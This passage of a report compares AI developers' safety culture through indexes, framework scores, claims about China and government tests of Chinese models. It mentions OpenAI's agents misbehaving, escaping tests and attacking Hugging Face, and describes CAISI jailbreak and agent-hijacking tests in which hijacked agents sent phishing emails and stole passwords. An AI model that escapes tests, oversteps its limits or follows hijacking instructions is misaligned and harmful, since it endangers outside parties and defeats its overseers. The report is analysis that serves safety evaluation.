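Every company in both editions except Meta lost points. Some of the changes are too small to mean anything. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, while Anthropic kept its C+ by a wide margin. The December edition had 35 indicators and eight experts. By July, two of those experts had left and one new expert had joined.

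The experts may have become stricter too. In risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+, and all three Chinese companies fell from a D or D+ to an F. The institute still praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing. Stricter grading is a more likely explanation than all five companies becoming much worse at assessing risk in seven months.

Only two of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators touch on safety culture. One covers how a company governs risk, including its culture and who is responsible for each risk. The other covers whether employees feel able to report a safety concern, which the experts judge from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party evidence. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

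The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. It surveyed the companies, not their staff, so the answers are official, unlike those in the anonymous surveys of air traffic controllers.

### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, looked at fewer documents in much more detail. The study covers the twelve companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework and then did so. Most of the researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management. They published the study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

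The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and grouped them into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means that its framework doesn't mention the matter, and 50% means that it gives a decent description with important gaps. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it.

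Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and that of Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also scored a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would average 54%, with 47% for identifying risks, 39% for analysing them, 54% for treating them and 75% for governance. A company at the median could therefore triple its score by adopting practices that other companies already use.

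But the 54% is based on promises, and nobody knows whether a practice that suits one company would work in another. Companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. These smaller companies may have better ideas, or may find it easier to promise things that nobody expects them to need soon.

Three criteria concern culture. The first is whether the framework contains a strong commitment from the company's leadership to managing risk. The second, risk culture, requires a commitment to building such a culture, or components of one such as training and safety drills. The third covers procedures for speaking up and protection for those who use them. The culture score is the average of the three:

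| Company | Leadership | Risk culture | Speaking up | Culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
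| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. They differ more sharply on speaking up, with some describing a protected channel for reporting concerns and the rest hardly mentioning one.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has the highest score for risk culture, 37%, which is the average of three scores. The researchers gave it 75% for passages in its framework about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers, and product managers", supporting this with training and open discussion, and interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs. They gave it 25% for leadership because it writes only in general terms about balancing innovation and risk, and 10% for speaking up because it mentions "communication channels" without making clear whether they protect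 anyone who reports a problem.

This score hardly affects NVIDIA's total. Culture makes up 10% of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total, so culture can add at most 2.5 percentage points. It adds about 0.9 points to NVIDIA's total of 16%. The total is therefore a poor measure of safety culture.

The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI isn't fully independent because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall and shares the top score for speaking up. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement, and they publish the passages and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that readers can disagree with them.

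### When practice differs from paper

Suppose two companies publish NVIDIA's text word for word. One trains its engineers every month and acts on what they report. The other held one training session two years ago. Both would get 75% for risk culture, because the criterion concerns what a company has written.

Something like this may have happened with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its culture score of 58% is the second highest, and Stelling and colleagues describe its safety culture as relatively strong, based on its framework. But the Future of Life Institute's expert graders gave xAI an F for governance, and the institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had also promised to share the results of its safety evaluations, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The institute could have missed some of xAI's safety work, since the company didn't answer the survey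 in 2026. Even so, a high score for xAI's framework doesn't rule out doubts about whether the company follows it.

Meta's result depends on which document the graders read. It scored 0% for speaking up because its safety framework doesn't cover the subject, although it has a separate whistleblowing policy. The institute considered that policy reasonable, but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that stops someone from criticising a company) and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

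OpenAI's case shows how quickly a grade can become outdated. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. By that date, some OpenAI staff had noticed the company's agents misbehaving, but nobody outside the company knew.

OpenAI's framework scored only 25% for its procedures for escalating incidents, which later proved to be a weak point. Stelling and colleagues had also noted that OpenAI dropped safety drills from its framework. But eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less for escalation, so nobody could have used this score to predict which company would have the accident.

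Changes to a framework are just as hard to interpret. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils that reviewed its safety decisions, then replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". Its score fell, but the same councils may still be reviewing its decisions. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a version of its framework from May 2025. In February 2026 it published a new version, which removed its commitment to pause development even if its competitors didn't. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which at least allows outsiders to dispute them.

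Documents still have some value as evidence. If a company has promised an anonymous reporting channel, its staff can demand one and journalists can check whether it exists.

### Why do Chinese companies get low grades?

The framework scores don't cover Chinese companies, because none had published a framework. Only the institute's index compares Chinese companies with Western ones. The institute's staff gave the experts a summary of Chinese AI rules for each domain, so that they wouldn't judge every company by Western habits of publishing voluntary policies. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

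In December the experts commended Chinese companies for several practices that their government requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute thought these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. By July the institute's emphasis had changed, and it wrote that the ratings of all three Chinese companies mostly reflected state regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. It also described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

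Low grades could mean that these companies are careless, that they disclose little, or that they rely on state rules where a Western company would write its own policy.

Disclosure clearly affects the grades. The five companies that answered the 2026 survey have the five highest grades, averaging 1.83 points, while the four that didn't answer average 0.58. Part of this gap is automatic, because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Companies with good practices may also be more eager to describe them. Answering doesn't guarantee a much better grade, since Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't.

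The grade for current harms is a better check because it depends least on company policies. It includes the results of safety tests that outsiders can run on a company's models. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- for current harms, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. But both Chinese companies got an F in risk assessment, where the experts relied on what companies had published about their own testing. Much of their low overall grade therefore seems to come from missing documents. DeepSeek did badly in both domains, so this explanation fits it less well.

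The current harms grade also partly reflects factors other than safety. It includes watermarking, where Chinese labelling rules probably help Chinese companies' scores, as well as safety incidents and military work, where a secretive company can look better than it is.

Reliance on state rules probably explains some of the rest. A company that has to report incidents to a ministry may see no reason to publish a policy on reporting them. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing also concern voluntary schemes, several of which have little to do with China. One indicator covers a reporting scheme of the G7, to which China doesn't belong, and another covers a European code of practice. A third records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which reflects the company's politics more than how careful its engineers are.

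State rules don't excuse a company from keeping its own promises. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six that hadn't done so. Mistral and the American company Inflection AI are also on the list. Relying on the state is also only as safe as the state's rules, and where those rules leave a gap, outsiders have no company policy to examine.

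The grades are therefore good evidence that Chinese developers publish less about safety than the leading American ones, but much weaker evidence about how Chinese engineers treat a worrying test result. They also don't support a simple ranking of countries, since the three failing companies come from the United States, China and France. The French company, Mistral, finished last although the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws.

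### What can insiders add?

Most of what we know about commercial pressure in AI companies comes from interviews with employees, who know things that no policy contains, such as how managers react when someone asks to delay a launch. But interviewers only hear from people who agree to talk. A company that chooses the participants may pick contented employees, while researchers who find them through friends or social media may get people with a grievance.

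Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones. David Robinson's account of OpenAI includes details about his team's workload that no outside grader could have found. But people who resign over safety are likely to be more critical than those who stay. Current employees are biased too, because their salaries and shares depend on the company.

Counting resignations is even less reliable than listening to what departing employees say. Suppose company A has 4,000 employees, 5% of whom are seriously worried about safety, and company B has 1,000 employees, 10% of whom are. If 2% of the worried employees at each company resign and go public, A will have four public critics and B two. A will look worse in the newspapers even though worry is twice as common at B.

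Contracts also affect whether people criticize a company publicly. If non-disparagement agreements work, the company with the most to hide may have the fewest public critics. Anthropic has promised not to impose agreements that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about it, so its former employees are freer to criticize it. Legal and political conditions, which differ between countries, also affect who speaks out. In December the institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about extreme risks from AI, but employees at another Chinese company might stay silent either because they are satisfied or because they are cautious.

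Whistleblowing policies are easier to compare than testimony. Anthropic's is among the most detailed in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Staff can anonymously tell the executive in charge of the framework if the company isn't following it. Complaints about that executive can go to the board. Anthropic also promised to protect staff who report and to periodically publish some information about their reports. OpenAI scored much lower because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but contains no promise not to retaliate.

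Outsiders can learn from a policy like Anthropic's what should happen to a complaint, but they would learn more from the number of complaints, how long the company took to deal with them and whether the people who complained still work there. As with incident reports, a low number wouldn't necessarily be a good sign.

Evidence from inside a company is most convincing when people with different interests give the same account. If a former researcher, a current engineer and the company's own incident report all describe warnings that never reached the leadership, the bias of each source matters little.

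### Assessing AI developers like nuclear plants

Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell how careful a company is from how much or how well it writes. An obvious solution is to send outside teams to assess AI developers' safety cultures, using the five methods used in the nuclear industry.

Some companies already accept outside checks, but these are much narrower. G42 has promised annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year in the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that an anonymous reporting channel exists without checking whether employees would be willing to use it.

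A proper culture assessment would first need access to people. The assessors should choose whom to interview, including on-call staff, contractors and people who recently left, and the company should release everyone interviewed from confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements for the interviews. A third party should hold the questionnaire answers, as in European air traffic control.

Assessors would also need records of decisions, especially ones that never became public: alerts, near misses, interrupted tests and postponed launches. Such records would allow a fairer judgement of the decision at OpenAI on 27 June not to stop the test. Assessors would also want to sit in on launch decisions and incident reviews. The company could allow all of this without handing over a copy of the model, its most valuable secret.

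Assessors would have to decide for themselves what to examine, which METR couldn't do at OpenAI. A regulator or a shared industry fund could pay for culture assessments, so that assessors didn't depend on a company's goodwill to be invited back.

Publication would be harder to agree on. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Z.ai, which wasn't among the twelve, has let outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship, so such an arrangement is possible. To reduce the pressure on staff to give favourable answers, the full results could go only to the company and its regulator. The public could be told the main problems, what access the team had, and whether the company had fixed the problems from last time.

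The nuclear method would need some changes. The assessors would have to write new questions for AI researchers, as EUROCONTROL did for aircraft designers. Comparing American and Chinese developers would also require tests of measurement invariance. Governments might not let a foreign team in. The timetable would need to change too, because an AI developer can release several models in the 6 to 18 months that a nuclear team waits before returning.

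## Is a catastrophic AI accident more likely to start in China?

Chinese AI companies get low grades mostly because they publish so little. The claim that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China predates those grades and rests on other evidence, mostly about the Chinese state and public. Bill Drexel, then a researcher at CNAS, argued for it twice, first with Hannah Kelley and then with Caleb Withers.

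### The argument

Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, an article for the magazine Foreign Affairs, wrote that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". A year later, Drexel and Withers wrote in the CNAS primer of an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would originate there. Their case has six premises:

| Premise | How it would raise the risk |
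|---|---|
| The Chinese public is optimistic about AI | Few people demand safeguards |
| The state wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Officials reward speed |
| China has a bad record of industrial accidents | Careless habits carry over to AI |
| Censors suppress news of accidents | Nobody has to learn from them |
| Officials hide bad news from their superiors | Small accidents grow into large ones |
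| China is behind the United States | A challenger accepts more risk to catch up |

Drexel and Kelley accept that an AI disaster could happen anywhere and that the United States also runs a high risk. Since their claim is a comparison, each premise has to be true of China and less true of other countries with advanced AI, especially the United States.

### Public optimism

The polling company Ipsos surveyed adults in 28 countries in late 2021. According to its *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022), 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country, compared with 35% of respondents in the United States.

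The gap persisted in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, with China above 85% and the United States below 45%, according to the Asterisk magazine essay *China's Last Bus*. In a University College London survey reported by the South China Morning Post (2026), less than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job.

The Chinese figure from 2021 is probably somewhat too high. Ipsos warns that its respondents in China were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, and across all countries such people trusted AI companies more. But people with higher education were only 11 points more trusting than those without it, so a skewed sample can't explain a gap of 43 points.

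The gap may have little to do with Chinese attitudes to danger. Ipsos found that people in emerging economies were generally more positive about AI than people in rich ones, and Saudi Arabia, at 76%, was almost level with China. The question used the word "drawbacks", which respondents could have taken to mean lost jobs or annoying chatbots rather than accidents.

People who are optimistic about AI may still want strict rules for it. In April 2024, China Brief's *Survey* (2024) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious, what they thought of AI. Of the students, 80% agreed that it would do more good than harm, and 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it. They had given their WeChat account names to be paid, so some may have chosen the answer that the government would like. Only 35% supported a six-month worldwide pause in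 developing large AI systems, compared with 51% to 61% in American polls a year earlier.

Asterisk gives another reason not to take the optimism at face value. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost their jobs in state companies because of market reforms, and many people learned from this that anyone who misses a big economic change gets left behind. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone who thinks AI is unavoidable may tell a pollster that it is beneficial, and most survey questions can't distinguish the fear of being left behind from enthusiasm. This fear isn't reassuring about safety, because frightened people can be in as much of a hurry as enthusiastic ones.

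Nobody has shown that developers take more care in countries where the public is more nervous about AI. France was among the most pessimistic countries in the Ipsos survey, at 31%, yet the French company Mistral finished last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, although one company proves little.

### The drive to lead, and the fear of being behind

China aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the pressure to meet that goal has grown since Drexel and Kelley wrote. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive met both the premier and President Xi Jinping.

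Drexel and Kelley argue that such drives end badly. They cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise at top speed, in which an estimated 30 million people starved, and a rocket that hit a Chinese town in 1996, when China was rushing into the satellite launch business. These cases show that Chinese governments have sometimes pursued speed with terrible results, but Drexel and Kelley picked failures. A fair test would also count drives that went well, such as the construction of about 50,000 kilometres of high-speed railway between 2003 and 2025. The Great Leap Forward is also weak evidence about how DeepSeek tests a model.

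The United States is also ambitious about AI, so if national ambition makes accidents more likely, it does so in both countries. Drexel's later report for CNAS, *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), urges the United States to extend its lead over China "to the greatest extent possible" and mentions Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build AI infrastructure.

The premise about being behind would distinguish the two countries, because only one can be behind. Drexel and Kelley write that challengers are often far more willing to take risks than established powers. This is plausible, since a company that expects to lose if it plays safe has less to lose by gambling. Sheehan (2024) reports in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind as about safety. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop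 is the greatest threat to security. Singer and Sheehan (2025) found in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth as the country's view of its relative position has changed. So how much risk China accepts probably depends on how far behind its leaders feel, and may change within a few years.

But being behind also has a safety advantage. The leader meets new dangers first, and a follower can read about them before its own models are capable enough to pose them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any Chinese developer is known to have had a similar accident. Drexel and Kelley reply that Chinese companies are good at adapting other people's systems and could strip out the safety features. This is a reasonable worry about anyone in any country who copies a model.

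A country's haste also depends on how it sees its own position, and even the leading country can fear losing its lead. Drexel and Kelley quote a US government commission's warning that China could overtake the United States within a decade. China also doesn't always act as if it were in a desperate race. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, points out that China refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips even after the American government allowed their sale. A country desperate to win would presumably have bought them, although China may have been protecting its own chipmakers.

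### Accidents compared with what?

Drexel and Kelley list many Chinese disasters, including toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011. They don't give an accident rate for any industry or compare China with any country of similar income.

Both omissions matter. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so at the same accident rate per person it would have about four times as many accidents. It was also much poorer when most of these disasters happened, and poor countries tend to have more accidents, as the aviation data showed. A fair comparison would set China beside countries like Brazil, Thailand or India. India, a democracy with a lively press, had the deadliest industrial accident in history in 1984, when gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal.

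Besides industrial accidents, Drexel and Kelley cite the scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, as an example of China's full-speed approach to technology. But he worked in secret, and the state sent him to prison. Drexel and Kelley reply that he initially received praise and that later legislation left loopholes for similar experiments. Those points support their argument better than the experiment itself does.

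Several dangerous Chinese industries have a good record or have improved enormously:

- **Civil aviation.** China has a lower recorded accident rate than the United States in Enomoto and Geisler's data, and Barnett counts it among the countries where flying quickly became much safer.
- **Nuclear power.** In a 2019 white paper, the Chinese government reported that none of its nuclear power plants had ever had an event at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale.
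- **Coal mining.** Official figures show deaths falling from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to about 225 in 2020, while output more than doubled.
- **High-speed rail.** The Wenzhou collision killed 40 people. No collision on that scale became known in the following decade, although the network grew several times over.

Most of these figures come from the Chinese state, which Drexel and Kelley accuse of routinely falsifying death tolls. Some mine deaths have certainly gone unreported. But to cancel out the reported improvement in mining, officials would have had to hide about 30 deaths for every one they reported in 2020, even if they had hidden none in 2002. Airliner crashes are harder to hide than mine deaths, because foreign passengers, manufacturers and insurers notice them.

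The record shows that China can learn from disasters. Drexel and Kelley wrote that the reforms after Wenzhou and the milk scandal had "limited impacts on public safety", but the railway's later record suggests otherwise.

China's safety record in aviation and nuclear power is an uncertain guide to AI. Chinese airlines fly mostly foreign aircraft under international rules, and the country's first large nuclear plants used foreign designs. Regulators can ground an airline or stop a reactor, and they have decades of other countries' accidents to study. AI has no comparable system of international inspection. China's aviation record is evidence that a Chinese industry can become very safe under strict supervision, but neither Chinese nor American AI companies have such supervision.

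### Censorship and hidden bad news

According to Drexel and Kelley, accidents in the United States lead to news coverage, public anger and new rules. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, for example, state legislators soon began work on safety regulations. In China, censors cut this process short, which leads to what Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia". They also think this amnesia explains the optimism in the polls.

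A state can learn from an accident that it won't discuss in public. In March 2022 a China Eastern airliner crashed, killing all 132 people on board, and three years later Chinese investigators had not published a final report. In 2021 the world learned of damaged fuel rods at the Taishan nuclear plant from American news reports, because a French company involved in running the plant had asked the US government for permission to help. Both were serious failures of disclosure, yet they happened in the two industries with the best safety records. Engineers and regulators can evidently make a technology safer without public scrutiny, though they have less reason to when no one can complain.

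Baidu's driverless taxi outage in Wuhan followed a similar pattern. News of it spread quickly, and the authorities reacted more strongly than many regulators would have dared. But Baidu published no explanation, so other companies had little to learn from.

The strongest evidence that a catastrophic AI accident is more likely to start in China is its officials' record of hiding bad news. In the 1990s, at least a million Chinese people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed early reports for years to protect their careers, and many were promoted anyway. The government covered up the SARS outbreak for about four months from 2002, then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. Even so, China took several weeks after the first recorded case of COVID-19 to acknowledge, on 20 January 2020, that the virus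 spread between people. Seven million people had left Wuhan by then.

Epidemics are a better guide to a large AI accident than poisoned toothpaste is, because an AI accident can also spread while people argue about whether anything is wrong. When Hugging Face was attacked, it disclosed the attack within days, before it knew who the attackers were. A Chinese company in the same position might have come under pressure to stay quiet, and each day of silence would have given the agents more time to attack someone else.

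Concealment isn't limited to authoritarian states. Fukushima happened in a democracy, and early warnings got lost at OpenAI with no censor involved. Both cases count against Drexel and Kelley's claim that the most acute risks of catastrophe come from authoritarian states. But journalists, courts and legislators in a democracy have more ways to force out the truth afterwards.

### Is a political system a culture?

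CNAS concluded in 2025 that China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations", was probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk among the channels it compared. But most of the evidence is about politics rather than culture. Censorship and the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 are government policies, and officials who bury a bad report may be responding sensibly to a system that punishes people for reporting problems.

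National safety culture, in the broad sense used here, includes institutions such as censorship. But calling censorship part of a culture makes it easy to assume that engineers who live under it are also careless with test results. An engineer who moves from Beijing to California is no longer subject to the censors, and nothing in the argument suggests that she would write worse software than her new colleagues.

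Calling the problem cultural also affects what people expect to change. Outsiders can do little but wait if local officials hide accidents because of deep-seated values. But if officials hide them because honesty ends careers, Beijing could change their behaviour by punishing concealment more severely than the accident itself. The failure after SARS suggests that money and new reporting systems aren't enough when those incentives stay the same.

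None of the six premises directly measures the habits of Chinese AI developers. Drexel and Kelley come closest when they say that Chinese technology companies still take pride in moving fast and breaking things, and when they quote Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, on risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". Lee's praise for his government's boldness is weak evidence about how engineers run their tests, and many American executives talk the same way.

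### Rules, scientists and a safety body

Drexel and Kelley anticipated that critics would point to China's AI rules, and replied that much of the legislation aimed to keep companies obedient and suppress information that threatened the regime. Sheehan partly agrees. China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to evaluate the safety of their algorithms, but mainly to stop the algorithms from spreading politically sensitive content or infringing on citizens' rights.

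The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise to make AI *anquan* could refer to controlling runaway models, stopping hackers or blocking banned political opinions.

Later rules seem to go further. The Cognitive Revolution describes Chinese testing requirements for consumer AI products as stronger than any American requirement at the time, though roughly equal to what leading American companies did anyway. It also reports that China's national AI safety standards explicitly cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control. A company can use the same department to test for political content and dangerous capabilities, so even censorship rules may create useful habits. But they may also take up time that testers would otherwise spend looking for worse dangers.

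Opinion among China's leading scientists has changed more clearly. In 2021 Wen Gao, who runs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the party leadership on AI, co-wrote a paper on systems that improve themselves until they far surpass humans. He and his co-authors warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in calling on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Sheehan points out that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate.

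In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The phrase appeared in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while a separate section dealt with online content. Sheehan therefore thinks the phrase refers to large-scale dangers rather than censorship, though it doesn't specify which dangers or what kind of oversight.

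In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that it is a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. In October 2025 the same three researchers reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese.

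The second article by Elmgren, Singer and Guest, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), also covers companies' safety promises. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resemble those made in Seoul. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had kept their promises. In a comment below the article, a reader disputes the point about DeepSeek, saying that the second round was only a work plan and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

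The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab made the most substantial progress. Together with Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing severe risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it, using software from Britain's AI safety institute. Elmgren and colleagues still consider Chinese safety work far less mature than American work.

Chinese scholars also write about these risks for foreign readers. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that experts in both countries increasingly recognise that "some risks are simply too large for any country to handle independently" (Xiao, 2026). She criticises the American talk of "winning the AI race" and proposes better channels for communicating about major AI incidents. She fears that governments will mistake a malfunction for an attack. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks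 from AI?* warns that public statements in China's political system aren't always straightforward evidence of what people think, and this applies to her article too. Her criticism of Washington suits Beijing, but her proposal would work against a government that wanted to hide its accidents.

All this shows that concern about catastrophic risk exists in China and has reached its leaders, though not that it outweighs the wish for growth. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found that policymakers and the public were still highly optimistic. But Drexel and Kelley's description of China as seeing few if any downsides to new technology was too simple in 2023 and is even more so now.

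### When the argument itself adds to the risk

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that stories of an AI arms race with China are making the United States less safe. American engineers worked out how to set limits on acceptable risk for dangerous technologies during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and defence and other safety-critical systems still have to meet such limits. Khlaaf and West think that people now use a supposed race with China to justify abandoning these limits in the case of AI, and they cite Drexel and Kelley's article as an example.

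This is a little unfair to the article, which advises American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work. The criticism fits Drexel's later report, *Promethean Rivalry*, better. He recommends that the United States talk less about risks when promoting its AI abroad, and suggests that outcompeting China in spreading AI abroad may do more for safety than limited agreements with China. He also wants American diplomats to keep working on AI safety, but discreetly.

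Spreading American AI faster is a sound strategy only if American AI is safer. If it isn't, the strategy spreads the danger faster. If American developers cut their testing short because they believe a careless rival is about to overtake them, the belief that China is the main danger will have made an American accident more likely. Chinese developers can justify cutting their own testing short with the same reasoning about Americans.

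The race story also suits people who sell AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's focus on China. That commercial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence than a list of disasters, but it doesn't make the story false, and some of the group's members were mainly worried about catastrophic risks.

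### What silence from China means

Counting serious AI accidents in China and the United States would be a nearly worthless way to compare the two countries. At present, the count would make the United States look much worse, since the best-known cases of agents escaping from tests all involve American companies.

Suppose AI agents escape from tests ten times in an open country and ten times in a secretive one. Outsiders have a 60% chance of learning about each escape in the open country and a 10% chance in the secretive one. On average, the public will hear about six escapes in the open country and one in the secretive country. The chance that the public hears about none is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, in the open country and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, in the secretive one.

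Silence from the secretive country is therefore very weak evidence, because it would be unsurprising whether its companies had no escapes or ten. American officials can't treat it as proof of hidden disasters, nor can Chinese officials treat it as proof of safety.

Other things distort the count too. A country with more advanced models has more opportunities for this kind of accident. Researchers who search only English-language news will miss Chinese cases, while foreign newspapers may give a Chinese failure more attention than a similar one at home.

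Accidents with victims abroad would make a better comparison, because the developer's government can't silence foreign victims. If Chinese AI agents broke into a European company, the company could announce it, as Hugging Face did, even if Beijing objected. However, the company might not know where the agents came from, and there are still too few such cases to compare countries.

### How much of the claim survives?

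The claim that a catastrophe is more likely to start in China combines two quantities: how many serious accidents a country has, and how likely each one is to grow into a catastrophe. With invented numbers for a decade:

| | Serious accidents | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country with the most advanced AI | 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Secretive country slightly behind | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |
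| The same country, if secrecy doubles the chance | 5 | 2% | 0.10 |
| The same country, if secrecy triples the chance | 5 | 3% | 0.15 |

Nobody knows the real accident numbers, and the evidence that Chinese AI developers have more accidents is poor. Optimism and ambition have no proven link with accidents, and the list of past disasters lacks any fair comparison. There is much better evidence that Chinese officials would be slow to admit a serious accident, and the delay would make it more likely to grow. Under CNAS's definition, that early mismanagement could by itself make the accident a catastrophe.

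There is a reasonable case that an AI accident in China is more likely to get out of control than the same accident in a country with a free press. Whether China is also the most likely starting point depends on how many accidents happen elsewhere, and for now the United States has the most advanced models and the largest number of known escapes. If Chinese developers catch up, they will face new dangers at the same time as their American rivals, and the slower spread of bad news in China will matter more.

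## Do AI models built in different countries differ in measured safety?

Outsiders don't need a government's permission to test a model they can download or pay to use, so testing avoids some of the secrecy that makes accident counts so unreliable. American and Chinese evaluators have both published comparisons since September 2025. In most of them, models from OpenAI and Anthropic resist misuse better than Chinese models, but it is much harder to tell whether this is a difference between countries.

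### What American evaluators found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). One test used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

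Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to make an AI agent abandon its user's task and follow the attacker's instructions. Agents based on R1-0528 followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents based on the American frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results for an open-weight model released that June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak, and no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. But it never refused to help develop working attacks on software when the request had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

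CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show how the models' safeguards compare. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models did so in 6 and 7 of 10.

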